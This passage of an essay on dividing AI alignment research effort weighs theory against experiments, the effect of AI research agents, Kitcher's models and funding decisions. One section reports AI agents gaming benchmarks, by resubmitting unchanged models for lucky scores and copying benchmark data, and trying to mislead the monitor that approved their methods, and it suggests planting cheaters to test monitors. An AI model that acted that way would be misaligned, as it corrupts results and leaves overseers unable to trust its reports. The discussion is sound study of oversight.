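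Checking a theorem's proof does not test the bridging assumption, which is that the theorem applies to real systems. Suppose agents produce 100 theorems with correct proofs, and the bridging assumption is true for 20 of them. A proof checker passes all 100, so the share that apply to real systems stays at 20%. Suppose an experiment then passes 80% of the theorems that apply and 20% of the rest. That leaves 16 that apply and 16 that don't, so the share rises to 50%.

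Resolution concedes much of this. It calls its future proofs "toy", says that even a formal proof would leave room for an experimental test, and admits that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Its plan is to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, not to prove that neural networks are safe, and then get developers to train models in ways that come as close as possible to meeting those assumptions. This is a better answer to the bridging problem than MIRI had, because developers could partly make the assumptions true. They would still have to agree to train models that way, and nobody yet knows how closely the training would have to meet the assumptions.

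Resolution's comparison with score-climbing is also fair in one respect. Benchmarks have their own bridging assumption, that a model which scores well will behave well in real use, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies. Agents can also improve a benchmark score by luck, which isn't possible with a proof.

Theoretical research is easiest to automate when the useful result is a disproof. If an agent found a counterexample to the Alignment Research Center's conjecture about circuits, the researchers could drop or repair that version of their theory, regardless of how real AI systems work. A proof would still leave them with the harder job of showing that the conjecture is relevant to language models.

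### Work that aligned AI could do later

Future AI research agents are a reason to discount the value of today's work. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* that anyone who applies this discount to s-risk research should also apply it to alignment research, since AI companies plan to delegate alignment work to AI, perhaps even the hardest parts.

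He describes two beliefs, apparently common among alignment researchers, that together suggest AI agents will replace much of today's human alignment work. The first is that aligning models on tasks people can check isn't very hard, and that companies would do it anyway to get useful products. The second is that models that only make predictions, and don't pursue goals, could safely help with the tasks people can't check.

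DiGiovanni also gives reasons for people to do some of the work now. They need practice to recognise good research and to produce examples for training the agents. Learning how hard the problem is can help society decide whether to build the systems at all. An early human mistake could also carry through every later generation of AI. He thinks these reasons apply to s-risks as well. He still thinks alignment work is more likely than s-risk work to make a counterfactual difference, but says that people exaggerate the gap.

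One reader accepted the conclusion, writing, "I do in fact discount the counterfactual value of alignment for exactly this reason". This is consistent, but the size of the discount can vary widely between projects. Suppose capable agents arrive in two years and multiply every λ by 20. The mathematician's theory then has λ = 0.1 for two years and 2 for the remaining three, so its gain falls from 3.9 years to 2.2. The crowded experiment loses only about 2% of its gain, because human rivals would almost certainly have finished it before the agents arrived.

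The discount doesn't apply to anything people need before they can safely hand work over to agents. Resolution notes that automated alignment research must be possible if human-level AI is possible, but that AI systems might become misaligned before they can do it. The mathematician can probably leave her theory to the agent if it would matter only for systems several generations later, but she can't if it would help people decide whether to trust an agent's alignment research.

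### What agents need before anyone can trust them

Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to look for cheating by their agents, and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their methods. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count includes only cheating that the monitors caught, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it. Researchers could estimate how many cases the monitors missed by planting cheating agents. If the monitors caught 30 of 40 planted cheats, the true number among the 1,601 attempts would be about 52.

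AI reviewers need a similar test. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether it recognises good work or just rejects everything. To find out, researchers would have to give it papers that experts admire alongside papers that experts reject.

Some dangerous faults have no benchmark because they are rare or no model has shown them yet, so an agent that needs a score can't work on them. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which faults the next generation will have. They also warn that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Experiments on those failures would take much longer than 30 minutes, and alignment research could fall behind research on making AI more capable.

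Research that people struggle to judge is the most dangerous to hand over to AI agents. Chen and colleagues cite Aleksandr Bowkis and others, who argue that an agent's errors in such research can go unnoticed because human judgement of it is unreliable. Much conceptual safety research is hard to judge in this way. Resolution says that building in enough error-correction is a hard research problem, and that automation may not work in time even if the agents are honest.

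In mathematics, someone outside the company has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. That list would help a theorist estimate λ by showing which kinds of problems agents still can't solve.

The mathematician could run a small test before choosing between the offers. Kosoy's group could give her a question whose answer it has found but not published, and she could spend a few thousand dollars having an agent work on it for a week. The group would then grade the agent's definitions separately from its proofs. If the definitions were good, her estimate of λ = 0.1 for the theory would be far too low.

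## How researchers and funders can divide their effort

If the agent fails that test, the mathematician can keep her low estimate of λ, but she still has to consider where everyone else is working, because how much one more theorist adds depends on how many people already do theory and how many do experiments. Twenty researchers can each make a sensible-looking choice and still leave no one working on a promising approach.

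### Two methods and twenty researchers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, modeled this problem simply by imagining chemists who all want to find the structure of one molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. But only model-building could have found this structure, so the chemists "are still working on the problem".

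In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds when n people use it is

> p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how much difference each extra person makes. The first few people help most. Kitcher also assumes that at most one of the two methods can work, so the field's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

Suppose 20 researchers are choosing between a method with p = 50% and another with p = 30%, and k is 0.2 for both.

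| How the researchers choose | On the likelier method | On the other method | Chance that someone succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone picks the likelier method | 20 | 0 | 49% |
| A planner finds the best split | 11 | 9 | 70% |
| Everyone wants to win a prize | 14 | 6 | 68% |

When all 20 people use the method more likely to succeed, the twentieth person adds 0.2 percentage points to its chance of success. That person would add 5.4 points, about 27 times as much, by switching to the method nobody is using.

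With N researchers in total, the best number for the likelier method is

> n = N/2 + (ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

which is 11.3 in this example. A field of only two people should put both on the likelier method. With 20 people, the likelier method would have to be about 55 times as promising as the other before everyone should use it.

The mathematician can therefore believe that experiments are more likely to succeed than theory and still do more good by working on theory. Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Du Toit may have been unreasonable to persist, but Kitcher thinks geology was better off because he did.

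If the 20 researchers moved one at a time, each choosing the method where they would add the most given where the others were, they would end up at the 11–9 split. In this model, that split is best for the field, so researchers reach it by correctly estimating their own counterfactual impact. They could miss it if they instead chose the method more likely to work, or the one that gave them the best chance of having worked on whichever method succeeded.

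In a forum post, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, the writer doubts that scientists who care only about the truth would all choose the same method, and expects some to prefer a neglected area because they could make discoveries there that nobody else is making. Some AI safety theorists probably chose their subject for this reason, but a field can't count on having enough of them.

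### What credit does to the split

The last case in the table is Kitcher's community of selfish chemists, who only want a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. When all 20 use the likelier method, each has about a 2.5% chance, and anyone who switches to the unused method would have a 5.4% chance. Chemists keep switching until 14 are left on the likelier method, and the selfish community does almost as well as the planner.

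Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied this kind of reasoning to how science gives credit. The first person to make a discovery gets the reward, and everyone else who was working towards it gets none, however close they were. Strevens argues that this rule helps to spread researchers across programmes in a way that benefits society, especially when a second success adds little to the first.

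In crowded empirical work, a second success often adds a lot because it replicates the first. Strevens's rule, which rewards only the first team, therefore gives people too little reason to replicate. Credit is less strict in practice, since scooped teams in structural biology still got 44% of the two teams' combined citations. This encourages replication, but it also encourages people to join races they will probably lose.

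The rule works worst for results that nobody can yet judge. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Suppose the second method is a theory, and its author gets credit for a correct result only 20% of the time because readers take so long to recognise it. A prize-seeker who moves to the theory now has a 1.1% chance of a reward, compared with 2.5% for staying. Nobody moves, so the field's chance of success falls back to 49%, even though the first theorist would add as much to it as before.

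Credit can also attract people to the wrong theory. If readers can't tell a correct theory from a persuasive one, they will reward the persuasive one, and students will choose to work on it. Open Philanthropy had difficulty judging MIRI's papers, which shows that some conceptual work is much harder to evaluate than a proposed structure for Kitcher's molecule.

Philosophers disagree about how much these models show, even about ordinary science. The models assume that scientists know roughly how many people use each method and how likely it is to succeed. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of judgements scientists already make informally. Michael Weisberg writes in his research summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, the models behaved in a qualitatively different way. Weisberg prefers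 to picture research as exploring an unknown landscape, in which scientists learn how good an approach is only by trying it.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) replied in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best way to search such a landscape, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that dividing the work helps. The mathematician shouldn't choose a theory just because it is unusual. In Kitcher's model, the second method is worth using because it has a 30% chance of working.

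### What alignment researchers think of the current spread

In 2024, AE Studio, the company behind the "neglected approaches" programme, asked alignment researchers whether the field was covering enough ground. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people. They rated statements such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then rated the same statements again to predict what the alignment community believed.

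Respondents generally didn't think that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well, or that the field was on track. Yet they rated evaluations and interpretability as the most promising research directions and theory as the least. Many of them apparently thought the field was too narrow while preferring the work that was already crowded. This is close to what Kitcher's model predicts when people choose the method more likely to succeed. Even if each respondent is right about which direction is most promising, too many people could be working on it.

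Respondents predicted the community's ranking of research directions very accurately, so the crowding doesn't seem to come from people not knowing one another's preferences. Berg and colleagues suspect that people favor evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term.

The survey has obvious weaknesses. Its sample isn't random, because AE Studio recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The company also has an interest in finding that the field neglects some approaches. About 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, but only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. The answers also don't show which missing approaches would be worth funding, and it is easy to agree that a field should try more things without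 naming one.

### What a funder can do that a researcher can't

Kitcher asks how a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control over scientists would assign them. A large funder is the nearest real equivalent. It can pay for many approaches at once and doesn't need any particular one to work.

If each agenda has a 5% chance of success, as in the earlier example, a funder can reasonably back a set of them even though almost all will fail, as long as they succeed or fail independently.

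The calculation is much less encouraging when the agendas share an assumption. Suppose all of them depend on one bridging assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, and each has a 25% chance of success if it is. Each agenda still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds can never exceed 20%:

| What the funder supports | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
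| 10 independent agendas | 40% |
| 20 independent agendas | 64% |
| 10 agendas with one shared assumption | 19% |
| 20 agendas with one shared assumption | 20% |
| 10 agendas with one shared assumption and 10 with another | 34% |

After the first ten agendas, ten more of the same kind add almost nothing, while ten that depend on a separate assumption add 15 percentage points. A funder should therefore compare the assumptions behind its projects. Two theorists who use different mathematics may both assume that advanced AI systems will resemble ideal agents, and if that is false, both projects fail.

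Minimum team size also limits how widely a funder can spread its money. If one researcher is enough to give an agenda its 5% chance, a budget for 20 people can fund 20 agendas, with a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If each agenda needs five people, the same budget covers only four, and the chance falls to 19%. Putting one person on each of 20 such agendas would produce nothing. Nate Soares has remarked that strong alignment researchers don't stack, which is true in the sense that adding more agendas can't make any single one finish sooner.

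Kitcher has a second formula for methods that need a critical mass. If m people are enough to use a method fully, its chance of success with n people, up to m, is

> p(3n² − 2n³/m) / m²

Suppose a method needs six people (m = 6) to reach its full 30% chance of success (p = 30%). One person working on it has a 2.2% chance, and three have a 15% chance between them. Suppose also that all 20 researchers are working on the other method, which also needs six people but has p = 50%, so each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. Nobody leaves alone, because that would lower their chance to 2.2%, but two who left together would each have a 3.9% chance.

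Kitcher concludes that a field can benefit from laboratory directors who take their staff with them when they change direction. A funder can achieve the same thing by paying for a whole team, without a director deciding for everyone. In this example, a researcher who cared about counterfactual impact would switch methods even if no one else did, because the crowded method already has 14 more people than it can use.

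### A researcher has one bet

The mathematician can't work on twenty agendas. If the theory she joins has a 5% chance of success, her years of work on it will probably not succeed.

This hardly matters for the field. If the field already has ten independent bets, each with a 5% chance of success, adding hers raises the chance that at least one succeeds by 3 percentage points, whether or not her career goes well. A researcher who cared only about the result could accept the same long odds as a funder. But she has to pay rent, stay motivated and possibly find another job, so three practical matters count for more in her choice than in a funder's.

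Personal fit, or how well suited she is to the work, matters more on an uncrowded project. Her skill counts on the experimental team only to the extent that it exceeds the next candidate's, whereas there may be no other candidate to work on the theory. With a five-year deadline and λ = 0.1, the theory's expected gain is 0.47 years if she has a 12% chance of success and 0.16 years if she has a 4% chance. The crowded experiment's expected gain of 0.3 years lies between these, so the right choice could depend entirely on whether she is good at this kind of theory.

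She can get some idea of her fit from a list by the founder of Refine, a programme for conceptual researchers. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) lists qualities these researchers need, any of which a brilliant mathematician could lack: a desire to start on the problem immediately, ideas of their own, the ability to make mistakes and change their minds, and tolerance for the emotional and material difficulties of working independently.

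Feedback is harder to get in conceptual research. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), the founder's earlier case for Refine, says that even established researchers get little feedback on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site. Newcomers get almost none, so they have to ask other researchers, whom they usually don't know yet. The essay also quotes Nassim Taleb on people whose work produces one rare success or none. They look like failures to their colleagues and relatives for years, and many find losing respect harder to bear than losing income.

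The option to abandon a theory early can lower the chance of success it needs to be worth pursuing. In the earlier example, a four-year theory needed a 24% chance of success to match four one-year experiments. If the mathematician can test the theory after the first year, and there is a 75% chance that the test shows it is hopeless, she can spend the other three years on experiments in that case. The theory then needs only an 11% chance of success at the start, as long as the test never rejects a theory that would have worked.

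This assumes that she can change jobs immediately. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, a response to Kitcher, stresses that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice, and that training and recruitment are therefore important. If she learns to fine-tune models in her first year as a theorist, she will find it easier to leave, and she can also run the test herself.

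### Refine and the attempt to produce new agendas

Conjecture, an AI safety company, started Refine because its founder thought conceptual alignment had too few distinct approaches. He blamed this partly on mentorship, because newcomers usually learn from an established researcher and absorb that researcher's view of the problem along with the skills. He also thought people wrongly believed they had to master mathematics, philosophy and machine learning, or read all the earlier work, before they could contribute.

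Conjecture ran the programme for three months from August 2022, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety research. The five participants got a stipend, travel and housing. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed them with the founder, and either developed them or wrote up why they had dropped them. The founder acted as a general critic and avoided steering participants towards an agenda of his own.

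Conjecture's program aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas, like Vanessa Kosoy, Steven Byrnes and John Wentworth. By the founder's own count, none of the five participants met that aim. Two were pursuing research ideas that weren't radically different from established ones, one was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before starting.

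He blamed recruitment first. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so it was never going to end up with a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought it should have selected more strictly for the traits on his list, since every participant needed to improve on at least one. The teaching should have included more exercises, an early effort to find flaws in existing views of alignment, and a brief overview of current research.

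Recruitment fails because the recruits share assumptions, just as the projects in a funder's portfolio do. Five people who read the same forums are unlikely to choose projects that succeed or fail independently, even if nobody tells them what to work on.

Refine is only weak evidence that such programmes can't work. A programme with a 20% chance of success with each participant would still have no successes among five participants about a third of the time. The founder also counted successes within weeks of the programme's end, when a radically new agenda would probably have been hard to recognise. But a programme that succeeded with half its participants would have no successes among five only 3% of the time, so Refine probably wasn't close to a reliable method.

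The participants also wrote about 25 forum posts, and all five said the programme had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. They were at least asked directly about counterfactual impact, though people who have just had three months of paid support may answer generously.

Conjecture didn't plan another round. The founder had come to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the next generation with the hard question of how to solve alignment. He thought this could be the right choice if the deadline was distant. He had his own plan for working on the question directly, and thought other people were better at running training programmes.

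### Funding a person whose direction you doubt

The Long-Term Future Fund also supported Alex Turner's research on impact measures, which quantify how much an AI system's actions change the world so that developers can discourage excessive changes. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, thought this research was very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of how Turner did his research, not of the direction he chose.

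Habryka probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one as large, if other alignment researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about the work. Without their support, he would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches and bringing dubious philosophical assumptions into the field.

Turner responded by asking LessWrong readers to explain their pessimism, and promised to reply only to clarify. He listed several possible reasons, including that competition might lead companies to skip a safety measure that took extra time or computing power. Another was that everyone would have to use the measure, because a single developer who set it too loosely could cause a catastrophe. Paul Christiano had raised a different worry, that people may lose control gradually as AI makes the world too complicated to steer. It isn't clear what "low impact" would mean in that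 case.

Funding a good researcher rather than a direction helps a funder who knows little about which agenda will work. If the direction fails, the grant isn't necessarily wasted, because the researcher may notice and move to something better. A funder could look for evidence that a researcher would do this, such as Turner's willingness to collect arguments against his own project.

Habryka's reliance on other researchers also shows how a funder might choose agendas. Suppose a funder has five advisers, each of whom independently likes a good unusual agenda 20% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. If it funds anything that at least one adviser likes, it funds 67% of the good agendas and 41% of the bad ones. If it requires a majority, it funds 6% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Majority voting is much better at separating good agendas from bad ones, but it rejects 94% of the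 good agendas that a fund for unusual work is supposed to find.

A single enthusiast is also less useful if the advisers think alike. If five advisers always agree, a funder gets only one opinion, and 80% of the good unusual agendas go unfunded. A funder seeking work outside the usual assumptions therefore needs at least one adviser who doesn't share those assumptions.

### Resolution and what happens when the money arrives

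Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, is the largest attempt so far to fund unusual alignment research. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to neural networks. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and describes its research as a set of theoretical and empirical bets, all of which could fail.

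It has a federated structure. A handful of research directors report to Geoffrey Irving but have a good deal of freedom to choose their research, hire people and run their teams. It is considering areas including supervision of stronger AI systems, learning theory, explanations of what models know, and game theory. The final list depends on which directors join.

Resolution's founders prefer one large organisation to many small groups partly because they expect different lines of research to inform each other. For example, singular learning theory might show when in training a developer can best influence a model, while research on supervision could show what behaviour to aim for. Separate groups that swapped ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years.

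They also want to share the cost of security and computing power. AI companies may not give outsiders their most advanced models without strong security, and a three-person theory group can't easily provide it.

Grouping the agendas may also make them fail together. Suppose collaboration raises each of ten agendas' chances of success from 5% to 8%, but all ten now depend on an assumption with a 50% chance of being true, such as AI agents speeding up theory enough to matter. The chance of at least one success is then about 41%, compared with 40% for ten independent groups at 5%. The directors' freedom protects against a shared opinion about which theory is best, but Resolution wants all its teams to use automation.

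Resolution's founders similarly think that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, mostly empirical ones. They admit that urgent work could narrow their own organisation's research in the same way.

Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a very large grant for the field. The total is 320 times what the same funder gave MIRI in 2016. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

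Whether this ends the neglect that justified the grant depends on what was scarce. Theory as a whole is no longer as short of money as it was. By Arb Research's estimates, at most 73 people work on theory, so an organisation of 40 to 80 people could plausibly double the number, even allowing for its engineers and experimenters. Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at the start, but Resolution expects much more philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's planned IPO.

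Experienced researchers are still scarce. Resolution says the shortage of people who could help found teams is one of the limits on spending the money well, and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting those people. When a researcher moves there from Timaeus or a government institute, the field gains only what she can do better at Resolution, plus the work of her replacement.

An individual agenda can also have few or no researchers even as the total grows. In Kitcher's model with p = 30% and k = 0.2, the first person to work on a method raises its chance of success by 5.4 percentage points, and the tenth raises it by 0.9. If Resolution puts nine people on a subject, the next person there therefore adds about a sixth as much as the first. The mathematician would still be joining a group of about three if Resolution puts nobody on Kosoy's theory.

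A researcher early enough in her career to need substantial mentoring may have little chance of working at Resolution, which doesn't currently plan to hire people at that stage. Its founders recognise that this could harm newcomers, and think that new ideas will become more valuable if AI agents take over more of the routine research. The base grant includes a small budget for funding other groups. A donor who wants to fund work that Coefficient Giving hasn't already paid for could support newcomers with their own agendas, particularly agendas based on assumptions that Resolution's directors don't share.
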